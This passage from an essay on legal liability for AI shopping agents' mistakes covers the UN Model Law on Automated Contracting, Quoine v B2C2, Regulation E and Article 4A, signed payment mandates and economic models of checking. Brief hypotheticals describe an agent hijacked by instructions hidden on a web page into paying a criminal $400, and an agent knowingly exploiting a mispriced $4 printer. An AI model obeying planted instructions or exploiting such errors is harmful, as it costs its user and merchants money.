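Other parts of the Act do more for people who check after the purchase. Pistorius describes a seven-day cooling-off period in which a consumer can cancel most online purchases without giving a reason. The Act counts any natural person who is the end user of the goods as a consumer, whether or not they buy for private purposes, so an owner who bought the ink in her own name might qualify. She could then check the cartridge against the printer when it arrived, but she would have to do so within the seven days.

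South Africa also has a version of UETA's exception for human error, which Pistorius traces to American and Canadian models. Under paragraph (e), it applies only when a person "interacts directly" with the other side's electronic agent. An owner who approved the wrong cartridge inside her own shopping assistant would struggle to show that she had interacted directly with the seller's agent, so the argument that approving a purchase lets an owner use the exception is weaker in South Africa than in the United States.

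### The UN model law: watched and unwatched systems

The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law on Automated Contracting to all states in December 2024. Article 5 protects contracts that no human reviewed, but according to UNCITRAL (2025), a court may deny effect to an unreviewed act if the contract itself requires a human to take part. A carmaker that wants a person to look at every large order can write that requirement into its supply contract.

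UNCITRAL wrote its older texts on the assumption that firms programmed or operated their own systems. Article 7 attributes an act to the system's user, even though its drafters knew that a third party now often runs the system and that the user may have little control over its programming.

The drafters also took care that supervising a system would not change its legal position. UNCITRAL defines an automated system as one that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". They included the awkward word "necessary" so that a system would not fall outside the law merely because somebody oversees it. The definition depends on what the system can do alone.

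UETA's definition, which refers to action "without review", leaves doubt on this point. If UNCITRAL had copied it, an office that approved each order might have lost the certainty and the relief that the Model Law offers. The seller can't see whether the office reviews its orders, so would not have known which rules governed the sale. A cautious firm might even have left its agent unsupervised to be sure of its legal position. Some governments also require human oversight of AI systems, so the law could have excluded the systems that regulators worry about most.

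### Unexpected acts under article 8

The drafters began from the principle that a firm that uses an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces. Article 8 softens this. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the counterparty "is not entitled to rely on that action" if two conditions both hold "in the light of all the circumstances":

- the party to which the law attributes the action "could not reasonably have expected the action"; and
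- the other party "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the first party did not expect it.

All of article 8 is in square brackets, which mark it as optional for states that enact the rest of the model law. The drafters generally assumed that existing contract law could deal with unexpected acts, and some were concerned that a special rule would interfere with it. Others thought that some countries would find such a rule useful. If a state enacts article 8, older remedies such as the law of mistake remain available.

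The order for the wrong cartridge fails the second condition because the seller did not know what printer the office had. Suppose instead that the agent orders 4,000 cartridges for an office that has bought two a month for years. The owner could hardly have expected that, and the seller should have realized this from its sales records. The seller could not then claim that the office had a contract to buy them.

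The second condition gives sellers a reason to screen incoming orders. It covers what the seller ought to have known as well as what it knew, so a seller can't protect itself by declining to look. Article 8 is rather generous to users because it sets no deadline for disowning an order. An office could apparently wait to see whether the price of ink rose before deciding whether to disown the 4,000 cartridges, though a court might well treat that as bad faith.

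### Does monitoring weaken the user's claim?

A user who monitors an agent closely learns what it gets wrong, which makes those errors harder to call unexpected.

UNCITRAL's answer is only partly reassuring. The first condition depends on what the user could reasonably have expected, not on what they actually expected. But information the user has about how the system works may count, although it need not be decisive if the user couldn't readily understand it. The second condition is worse for the careful user because it assumes that the user "did not expect the action". A seller can hardly have known that about a user who did expect it.

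Suppose the office's agent sometimes reads "a pack of ten" as "ten packs". This happens twice in a year and wastes $400 each time, and the orders are so out of character that the seller ought to notice. An audit of past orders would cost $100 and reveal the fault. Changing the settings would cost another $300 and cure it. What the office pays over the year depends on how a court reads the first condition:

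| What the office does | Only information the office already has counts | What a reasonable audit would have shown also counts |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | $0 | $800 |
| Audit, but leave the fault | $900 | $900 |
| Audit and fix the fault | $400 | $400 |

Auditing and fixing is the cheapest course for the office and the seller together. If a court considers only what the office already knew, however, the office does best by staying ignorant and disowning both orders. If the court also considers what a reasonable audit would have revealed, the office does best by auditing. UNCITRAL's list of relevant circumstances is open-ended, so a court could adopt the second reading, and it should, but the drafters did not commit themselves. (In this example the seller may be the better person to catch the error, perhaps with an automatic question about any order ten times the usual size. That is an argument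 for leaving some of the loss with the seller.)

The danger is real but limited. A user who learns from ordinary monitoring that an agent sometimes picks the wrong cartridge still wouldn't expect it to order 4,000 of them, so the monitoring shouldn't undermine a claim about such an order. A user who finds a fault can also usually fix it, after which a repeat would be unexpected again. Users lose out if they find a fault and leave it unfixed, and they deserve little sympathy unless the repair would have cost more than the errors.

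### Draft contract terms for firms that can't wait

By the time UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law, more than 90 states had enacted its 1996 predecessor on electronic commerce. It isn't clear that any state has yet enacted the new one. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a model statute meant to make it easier for Commonwealth states to adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one.

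In the meantime, firms can put similar rules into their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer draft terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, dated May 28. They prepared the draft for the European Law Institute, which proposes legal reforms, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The Institute has not yet approved it, and it covers only dealings between businesses.

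Several of its terms reward supervision before the agent starts work. Each firm must make sure its system's settings match the limits in the contract. The parties can also agree on a list of approved systems. In one version, a firm that uses an unlisted system must cover any losses this causes and may lose the right to disown unexpected outcomes.

The parties can define "unexpected" acts as those outside the limits in the contract, those the parties could not reasonably have expected, or those that depart from limits the user set. A definition based on recorded limits avoids the audit problem, because the user's knowledge no longer matters. But the seller may be unable to see those limits. If the contract left the amount open, an office could set its agent's spending limit at $50, not tell the seller, and disown any larger order that the agent placed by mistake. Unlike Article 8, this definition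 would not protect a seller who had no way of knowing about the limit.

The draft also has four versions of what follows from an unexpected outcome. In the strictest, a firm that fails to give prompt notice stays bound. The firm has to check what the agent has done before it can give notice, so this version rewards review after the act. How strongly depends on when the notice period starts, which the draft leaves open. If it starts when the agent acts, the firm has to check its orders regularly, but if it starts when the firm finds out, a firm that never checks can't miss the deadline. Another version releases a firm that objects promptly only if the other side agrees, and a seller with a profitable order has little reason to do so.

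### Quoine v B2C2: a password and thirteen trades

The best-known judgment on unexpected deals between machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market-maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that customers had somebody to trade with. Its Quoter program set those offers using prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to Quoter. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped posting new offers, and the old ones dwindled over the next six days.

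By April 19 so few offers remained on the exchange that its software wrongly calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed from Quoine. It then automatically bought ether for the customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a smaller market-maker, whose software also lacked information. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed it to use a price of ten bitcoins per ether if the exchange had too few offers to work from. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades at roughly 250 times that rate, receiving 3,092 bitcoins instead of about 12.

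Quoine noticed the trades the next day, cancelled them and took the bitcoins back, but its terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won at trial, and then on appeal by four judges to one.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side did not know but should have, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

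Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, examined the programmer's knowledge and intentions. B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and the judges could trace the price to the person who had chosen it. They asked whether Boonen knew or ought to have known, when he wrote the program, that only somebody making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They concluded that he was not. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also thought that Pulsar and Tomita were mistaken in assuming that the exchange would work, but not about the terms, since the programs had run as written.

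The majority did take into account anything B2C2 learned before the trades. If Boonen had discovered the fault on April 18 and left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 could have lost its gains. This gives a counterparty a reason not to watch its own system too closely, although the court said it would treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen had more or less answered that question at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed the reversal because the error was obvious and nobody had suggested that undoing it would harm B2C2 or anyone else. He did not think Quoine's carelessness settled the matter, because a mouse chewing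 through a cable could have caused the same trades.

The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards. The parties had agreed to let their programs trade and had not bargained for "a right to review, confirm or invalidate" the results.

### What the ruling rewards

The majority's approach rewards safeguards that a firm sets up in advance. Once the trades had gone through, it made no difference how quickly Quoine spotted them. Quoine could have installed an alarm that went off when its own market-making stopped, or a limit on how far a trade could stray from the market price. It could also have reserved a right to cancel absurd trades. It had tried to do so in March 2017 by posting a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the statement had never become part of its contract with B2C2.

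Pulsar and Tomita had almost no way to supervise the trades. The exchange's software bought ether for them without contacting them first, and they could not have known what price they would pay. Quoine was the party that could easily have prevented the error, so there is a good argument for making it bear the loss.

The size of that loss is harder to defend. Most of B2C2's gain was a transfer, like the price of the ink, and only a small part of it was waste. A firm that stands to lose 3,080 bitcoins to a counterparty has reason to spend far more on precautions than the error costs society as a whole. Mance's approach would reduce this distortion and give traders less reason to place absurd offers in the hope that someone's software accepts one. But reversing trades has drawbacks too. Before Quoine took the bitcoins back, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of that amount on nine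 other exchanges.

### When nobody chose the price

The majority's method works less well for systems that don't behave deterministically. Boonen had chosen the number ten himself, but the engineers who build a general-purpose shopping agent don't choose prices, and its user may have typed only "reorder ink when it's cheap". Neither the engineers nor the user has considered whether some future offer could only be a mistake. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

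Suppose a seller's pricing software drops two zeros and offers a $400 printer for $4. A buyer's agent records in its log that the price must be an error, then orders fifty. If only human knowledge counts, the buyer may be able to keep the printers, since no human knew of the error. In a comment that the court discussed, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had warned against an approach that let firms escape the law of mistake simply by automating. The majority answered that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. That test can be applied to Boonen, but it is hard to apply to an engineer who never thought about printers.

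Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, agrees with the result in Quoine but argues that the Singapore courts were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. The criticism fits the trial judge better than the appeal judges, who also considered what the person running the software learned later. Dhanoa suggests first asking whether the party who used the software had assumed the risk, an idea from American contract law. A court could ask that about unpredictable software without finding a programmer to question, for instance by considering whether the user had run an agent without a spending limit.

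Article 8 also gives a better result in the case of the cheap printers, because a reasonable buyer would have known that the seller did not expect to sell them for $4. It is less clear whether article 8 would have helped Pulsar and Tomita. They could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, but the exchange's "irreversible" clause might count as an agreement to exclude article 8. The result would also depend on what B2C2 ought to have known. UNCITRAL's test refers to a reasonable person "in the same situation", which could mean a trader looking at the screen or one who, like Boonen, had left the software to run by itself. The drafters considered adding guidance on how to judge the state of mind of people who act through software, but left this to the courts.

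## Payment law: losses that depend on how soon the customer reports

Contract law determines whether the owner owes the seller for the ink. When money leaves an account without authority, payment law usually divides the loss between the customer and the bank. An American consumer's share depends on how soon she tells her bank. This rule comes closer than any in UETA to charging people for not checking, though it is doubtful whether it covers an AI agent's mistakes.

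### What a late report costs

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation E, which covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The regulation does not cover office accounts, so suppose the owner works from home and pays for her ink with a household debit card.

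The customer's liability, in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, rises in three steps:

- If she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her card is lost or stolen, she bears at most $50.
- If she takes longer, she bears at most $500. This consists of up to $50 of what the thief took in those two days, plus whatever he took between then and her report.
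- If an unauthorized transfer appears on a statement and she does not report it within 60 days of the bank's sending the statement, she also bears every later transfer until she does report, without limit.

For the extra liability in the second and third steps, the bank must show that a prompt report would have prevented the transfers.

Suppose a thief steals the card on a Monday, the owner notices the same day, and the thief takes $400 that evening. If she reports it the next day, she bears $50. If she waits until day 10, or until after the statement deadline, she still bears only $50 of that $400. Delay costs her nothing on money that has already gone, but it does cost her if the thief comes back. Say he would take another $300 on day 7 and $600 on day 100, and the bank sends the statement on day 30, so that the 60 days end on day 90:

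| She reports on | The thief has taken | She bears | The bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $400 | $50 | $350 |
| Day 10 | $700 | $350 | $350 |
| Day 101 | $1,300 | $950 | $350 |

The bank loses the same amount in every row. Apart from the first $50, the owner pays for exactly the losses that a prompt report would have prevented. The $500 cap can break this pattern. If the thief had taken $1,000 on day 7, the owner would have borne $500 by day 10 and the bank the rest. Charging the owner for delay is sensible because she is the person best placed to recognize a payment that isn't hers. The bank's $350 loss gives it a reason to spot the thief on the first evening, before anyone could expect her to call.

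Regulation E increases a customer's liability for reporting slowly, but not always for failing to look. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a customer's carelessness cannot increase her liability, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. The two-day reporting period also starts only when she learns of the theft. If she didn't notice that the card was missing until day 10 and reported it at once, she would bear $50 instead of $350. She can therefore be better off not knowing, as a user can be with unexpected acts under the UN model law.

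The 60-day clock limits this advantage, because it runs from the day the bank sends the statement, whether or not the owner opens it. If she reads each statement soon after it arrives, she will never miss the deadline. Each statement covers a month of payments, so reading it takes far less effort per payment than walking down the corridor before every ink order.

The statement deadline matters even more when the thief uses no card or code, because the first two steps don't apply and the customer bears no loss if she reports in time. In one of the CFPB's examples, a thief takes $200 from an account this way and another $400 on the 61st day after the bank sent the statement. The customer doesn't report the first transfer until the 62nd day, so she may have to bear the full $400.

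### Whether an agent's mistake counts as unauthorized

These limits protect the consumer only against "unauthorized" transfers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if "a person other than the consumer" initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of accessing the account. The official comment cites a family member or co-worker who exceeds the permission given. The consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make them.

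If this exclusion covers AI agents, the three steps no longer apply, and the reporting deadlines don't affect the owner's loss. Suppose the agent orders the wrong cartridge at three in the morning and the owner calls her bank at eight. Her call protects her against the agent's next order but not this one. She still has strong reason to supervise the agent beforehand and to cut off a bad one quickly.

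Lawyers disagree about whether the exclusion applies. Tang (2026), in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, regards the matter as mostly settled. On this view, a user who lets a person or an AI pay from her account must accept the resulting payments unless the bank broke its own security procedures or knew that she had withdrawn permission. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats it as an open question whether giving an agent access to an account counts as handing over an access device. The association represents banks, which would benefit if giving access counted, so its doubts carry some weight.

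The user pays for a transfer made by her software agent even though the agent isn't a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization. She could argue that the exclusion for a person who received the card therefore doesn't apply to the agent. But a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is only her tool, she initiated the transfer herself. If the provider initiated it, the exclusion applies because she gave the provider her card details.

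The requirement that the consumer receive no benefit is a further obstacle. An owner who gets the wrong cartridges has received something, even if she can't use it. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an agent's purchase of the wrong replacement filter at double the price may well count as authorized under current interpretations.

A user whose agent was hijacked has a better case. Suppose a criminal hides instructions on a web page, and the agent follows them and sends him $400. The user authorized the agent to make payments but gave the criminal no permission. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who made it got the card or code by fraud or robbery. The bank would answer that the criminal never obtained her card or code, since the agent made the payment. The Consumer Bankers Association lists compromised agents among the unresolved cases.

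Two other arguments avoid the exclusion. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that they can be liable for "errors" that include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones. This probably doesn't help with the ink, since the bank sent the right amount to the right seller. The other argument is that the agent's provider may itself be a "financial institution." According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, that term can cover any firm that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers, so a provider that runs its own wallet might qualify. Consumers aren't liable for erroneous transfers by a financial institution's employees, and a court could extend that rule to its software. The provider, which knows most about the agent's error rate, would then bear the loss.

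The outcome of this dispute affects supervision because it changes the owner's share of the loss. In the running example with a 3% error rate, a $1 check is worth $1.68 to an owner who bears the full $80 loss. If the wrong order counted as unauthorized and her share were capped at $50, the check would be worth $1.05, barely more than it costs. Protecting consumers from their agents' mistakes would therefore give them less reason to read each order, though they would still have to report in time.

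### Banks that would rather not carry the risk

A bank can't easily check an agent's purchases. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. It could notice an order for 4,000 cartridges but not an order for a single cartridge of the wrong kind. A bank that had to pay for such mistakes might block agents altogether.

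Some banks have already started to do that. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reported in October that major American banks were detecting and deleting third-party agents. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Wells Fargo told its customers in November that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money.

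Terms like these may have less effect than they seem to. No agreement between a bank and a consumer can raise her liability for an unauthorized transfer above Regulation E's limits. If an agent's mistake counts as an authorized transfer, she is liable even without such terms. But the terms may still discourage customers from reporting losses that the bank would have had to refund, which is bad for a system that depends on prompt reports.

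Regulators have begun to examine the terms but have not settled the underlying question. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported in December that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* reports that the regulator is working out how its consumer protections should apply to agents' purchases. At the conference PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

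*Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), by Chargeflow, which sells merchants software for fighting payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had asked the CFPB in March to make sure that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed. Courts may address the issue before the CFPB does, as lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the growing use of agents to lead to litigation.

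### Credit cards and the card networks

Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. A cardholder bears at most $50 of the unauthorized charges made before she notifies the card issuer, and this limit does not rise if she reports late. But a charge counts as authorized if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority roughly means that the cardholder made it look as though the person had permission. Tang thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

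Credit cards, however, let the owner dispute the purchase itself. She can object to goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and she generally has 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge. When her agent orders the wrong printer cartridge, she has a better case if she checks it on delivery and refuses it than if she leaves it in a cupboard until the old ink runs out. The rule therefore gives her a reason to check goods when they arrive, which is a convenient time to do it.

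The merchant, not the bank, usually bears the loss from such a dispute, and a merchant with too many disputes can face penalties or lose its card processing. Tang warns that customers who merely dislike what their agent chose will be tempted to describe the purchase as a failure of delivery or acceptance. Such disputes weaken the user's reason to supervise the agent and give merchants a reason to show their terms clearly before the agent buys.

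The card networks protect customers from theft more than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that all the major networks have promised cardholders zero liability for unauthorized transactions. This largely removes the extra liability that Regulation E imposes on customers who report debit-card theft late. The networks made this promise to make people comfortable using cards, and it presumably worked.

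Visa is much stricter about agents. According to Chargeflow, its rules of October 24, 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any actions taken by an "Agentic Payment Provider", Visa's term for a platform that lets users buy through agents. The provider must verify the cardholder's identity and consent in advance, use only the criteria she has set, and keep each order confirmation available for at least 120 days. She can check the confirmations, but Visa created no separate dispute procedure for mistakes she finds. Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents in April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons.

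An agent may also pay without using the card networks. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay instantly in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. The protocol gives nobody a right to reverse a payment, so reporting a mistake quickly may not reduce the user's loss. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower prices will choose such payment methods on their own. A user who wants to keep her dispute rights would have to restrict how the agent pays as well as how much it spends.

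### Businesses: bound by the security procedure

Businesses get much less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs wire transfers and other payment orders that a business gives its bank, but not card purchases. The bank and the business can agree on a security procedure, such as a password plus a one-time code. Under section 4A-202, an order that passes the procedure binds the business even if nobody authorized it, as long as the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith.

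Suppose a criminal obtains a firm's password and code and orders a $50,000 wire. If the bank checked both as agreed, the firm normally bears the whole loss, with no equivalent of the consumer's $50 limit. Calling the bank the next morning doesn't reduce the firm's loss unless the bank can still get the money back.

The firm can avoid liability by showing that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. Courts consider, among other things, the size and frequency of the firm's usual payments and what other procedures the bank offered. The firm also avoids liability if the bank did not follow the procedure, or ignored a written instruction limiting which orders it could accept. A spending limit given to the bank in writing therefore protects the firm better than one that exists only in the agent's settings. If the bank pays $50,000 despite a written limit of $10,000 that it had agreed to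 follow, it can't hold the firm to the payment by pointing to the correct password.

Section 4A-203 gives the firm one more way to avoid the loss, but it is narrow. The firm must prove that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from someone it had trusted with its payments, or from someone who got access through the firm's own systems or information. A firm could meet this test if its bank leaked the password, but probably not if its own AI agent did, because the information would have come from a source the firm controlled, however carefully the firm guarded it. The firm would also struggle to meet the test if its agent sent $50,000 to the wrong supplier, because the employee who connected the agent to the account was someone the firm had trusted with payments.

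Agents also make it harder for a firm to accept the strongest security procedures. A bank might offer to require two employees to approve each large payment, which an unattended agent can't do. If that procedure is reasonable and the firm refuses it, chooses a weaker one and agrees in writing to be bound by it, Article 4A treats the weaker one as commercially reasonable. The firm gains speed but gives up most of its chance of holding the bank liable. Accepting the offer would not guarantee real review, because the bank has followed the procedure once both employees click to approve, whether or not they have checked the payment.

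A business that reports a bad payment late loses little money at first. The delay matters legally only when the bank owes a refund, for instance because the bank skipped a step in the procedure. Under section 4A-204, the firm must take ordinary care to find the bad payment and report it within a reasonable time, at most 90 days after the bank notified it of the payment. If it doesn't, it loses the interest on its refund but still gets the refund. On $50,000 at 5% interest, a firm that reported after 120 days would give up about $820. But if the firm does not object within a year of being notified, section 4A-505 bars the claim entirely, and the firm loses the full $50,000.

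The two systems therefore encourage different kinds of supervision. Regulation E gives consumers a reason to read their statements and report problems quickly, and gives banks a reason to catch fraud early. Article 4A gives a business a reason to protect its passwords and limit its agent in advance, and gives its bank a reason to offer a sound security procedure and follow it exactly. Neither gives the bank much reason to ask whether the customer wanted what the agent bought.

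### What a signed approval proves

When a consumer disputes a transfer, the bank has to prove that it was authorized. Companies have therefore built protocols that record what a user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with signed records called mandates. According to FBT Gibbons, an intent mandate and a cart mandate tie the purchase to the limits the user stated. Chargeflow reports that Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026, and that a newer version supports purchases while the user is absent.

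An intent mandate for the ink might record a general instruction to buy black ink for under $30 any time this month. A cart mandate would record a specific purchase, including the cartridge number, the seller and the price. The signature is a code computed from the text with a secret key, so it no longer matches if anyone later changes a single digit of the cartridge number. This makes it hard for a hijacked agent to get approval for one cart and then buy another.

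A signed cart is good evidence that the owner's key approved that exact purchase, but poor evidence that the owner read it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on November 13, 2026, asks users to approve each payment with biometric verification such as a face scan, according to Chargeflow. A face scan can confirm who is holding the phone, but not whether they are paying attention to the purchase. Visa says its own system links each agent purchase to a verified user and their "explicit instruction", which keeps the consumer "fully in control". The user's identity can be checked, but the consumer's control depends on whether they review what is on the screen.

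An intent mandate is even weaker evidence that the user reviewed the purchase, since the user signed it before there was a purchase to review. But it may reflect more thought, because choosing a price limit takes more effort than glancing at a phone. It also makes some disputes easy to settle. If the limit was $30 and the agent spent $45, the agent clearly exceeded its instructions.

A mandate that says only "black ink" doesn't help when the agent buys the wrong cartridge. Tang gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as specified but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It* similarly complains that the records Visa requires preserve what the agent bought but not how it interpreted its instructions.

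A signature or confirmation click that makes authorization easier to prove gives the user more reason to read first, but merchants and providers get their evidence whether or not she reads. Tang advises providers that a checkbox isn't enough and that the record should establish what the consumer reviewed, though in practice it can show only what the screen displayed.

A long series of approvals may reveal more than any one of them. Suppose the owner has signed 200 carts and never rejected or changed one. If the agent gets 3% of orders wrong and a real check catches 70% of those errors, an owner who checked every cart would have only about a 1.4% chance of finding nothing to reject, so her record would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. If the agent gets only 1% wrong, the chance is about 25%, and the same record would be very weak evidence. A court would need to know the agent's error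 rate to judge how strong the evidence is.

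## Economic models of liability and monitoring

The checking formula treats an agent's error rate as fixed, but the provider largely chooses it. A rule that gives users a good reason to check may give providers no reason to build a better agent. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model both the user's decision to check and the provider's decision about how good an agent to build, and ask who should pay when an expert relies on a wrong AI recommendation and a third party is harmed.

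### An engineer, an AI and a footbridge

Their examples include doctors, lawyers and engineers. An engineer might have to choose between a standard design for a footbridge and a cheaper new one. The standard design is safe and earns her nothing extra. The new one earns her an extra $20,000 but has an even chance of a flaw that would cause $100,000 of harm to other people and cost her $10,000 in lost reputation. Without more information, she should choose the standard design.

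She can also consult an AI, and events then run in this order:

1. The provider decides how accurate to make the AI and sets a price. The engineer sees the price but not the accuracy, though she can work out what a profit-seeking provider would do.
2. She buys the AI, which tells her whether the new design is sound.
3. She can pay $2,000 to verify the recommendation.
4. She picks a design, and any harm follows.

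"Accuracy" here means the chance that the AI is working from sound information, in which case its recommendation is always right. Otherwise the AI is hallucinating, and its recommendation is right half the time. An AI with 80% accuracy is therefore right 90% of the time. The engineer's check catches 80% of hallucinations and never flags an AI that is working from sound information.

Suppose the AI is 80% accurate and recommends the new design. There is still a 10% chance of a flaw, so building without a check is worth $20,000 minus 10% of $110,000, or $9,000, counting the harm to others. If she checks, there is a 16% chance that she finds a hallucination and goes back to the standard design. In half of those cases she avoids a flawed bridge, which saves an average of $7,200 per check. In the other half the AI was right by luck and she gives up a good design, which costs an average of $1,600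 per check. After subtracting the $2,000 for the check, checking raises the value of the recommendation by $3,600, from $9,000 to $12,600.

### If the engineer pays for the harm

An engineer who is liable for the harm bears every cost and benefit of her decision, so she checks exactly when a check is worthwhile for everyone. At high accuracy, that means she checks when:

**chance of a hallucination × 80% × ½ × ($90,000 − $20,000) > $2,000**

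The $90,000 is the net loss from building a flawed bridge, and the $20,000 is what she forgoes if she drops a good one. The condition holds if the chance of a hallucination is above about 7%, so when accuracy is above about 93%, she is right to build without checking. Between about 33% and 93%, she checks. Below about 33%, she keeps to the standard design, because building unchecked is too risky and the expected gain from checking the recommendation is less than the $2,000 it costs.

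This rule gives the provider no incentive to improve the AI's accuracy. The engineer can't see the accuracy, so the provider can't charge her more for improving it, and the provider pays no damages. It therefore leaves accuracy at the technology's existing baseline. The engineer foresees this and pays only for the baseline, so neither can bring about a better AI, even though both might gain from one.

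De Chiara and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if accuracy were public. The provider could then charge for each improvement, and making the user liable would produce both efficient checking and efficient investment. So the case against leaving losses with users depends heavily on how little they know about error rates. For example, the office that would need more than three years of ink orders to audit its agent knows very little about the agent's error rate.

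### If the provider pays for the harm

A liable provider has a reason to invest in accuracy. If the engineer doesn't check, each extra percentage point saves the provider $500 in expected damages every time the AI recommends the new design.

But she now has no reason to check. She gains $20,000 from the new bridge and risks only her reputation. Even if she discovered that the AI had been hallucinating, building would still be worth $15,000 to her, because she would have an even chance of losing $10,000. A check couldn't change her decision, so she never checks, however accurate the AI is. At 80% accuracy, the expected harm to others rises from $2,000 to $10,000, and the total value of the recommendation falls from $12,600 to $9,000. The provider would have to raise the accuracy to about 87% to make up the difference, before counting the cost of the improvement.

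A liable provider can limit the harm from a bad AI by pricing it too high for anyone to buy. At 20% accuracy, the provider would expect to pay $40,000 in damages per favourable recommendation, but the engineer would pay at most $16,000 for one, so the provider would do better not to sell.

Overall, making the user liable can be the better rule only in the middle range of accuracy, where it induces checks that are worth making. Once the AI is good enough, nobody should check and nobody does, and only a liable provider has a reason to go on improving it. The best rule may therefore change as the technology gets better. (An argument for binding users that was sound for the clumsy agents of 2025 could be out of date within a few years.)

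User checking can also weaken the provider's incentive to improve accuracy. If the provider is liable and the user's checks catch 80% of the hallucinations, an extra percentage point of accuracy saves the provider $100 instead of $500. The AI may therefore end up less accurate when users get better at checking.

### How provider liability can cause too much checking

People do not always check less when someone else pays for the harm. Suppose a failed bridge would cost the engineer $60,000 in reputation, with everything else the same. She checks when the accuracy is between about 44% and 96% if she is liable, and between about 18% and 75% if the provider is liable.

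Provider liability produces too little checking when accuracy is between 75% and 96%, as one would expect, but too much when it is between 18% and 44%. At 30% accuracy, for example, she should abandon the new design. If the provider is liable, she instead checks the recommendation and builds if she finds nothing wrong, which is worth $2,600 to her. The check is worthwhile to her because she fears for her reputation. But a 7% chance of a flawed bridge remains, and the provider bears the expected harm of $7,000, so everyone together loses $4,400. The check is wasteful because it makes her willing to build when she should not.

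In practice, a provider that anticipated this would probably charge more than she was willing to pay. The problem is more likely to arise when she already has the AI, for example through a subscription she bought for other work.

### Letting users off if they check

One compromise is to make the user liable unless she checks, and the provider liable if she does. De Chiara and colleagues analyze this rule and find that its effects depend on what a court can verify. The table shows the average results when the AI recommends the new design, with accuracy at 80% and the reputational loss back at $10,000.

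| Who pays for the harm | What the engineer does | Harm to others | Value to everyone | Provider's saving from one more point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Checks, and builds if she finds nothing wrong | $2,000 | $12,600 | $0 |
| The provider | Builds unchecked | $10,000 | $9,000 | $500 |
| The provider if she checked, and a court can verify what she found | Checks, and builds if she finds nothing wrong | $2,000 | $12,600 | $100 |
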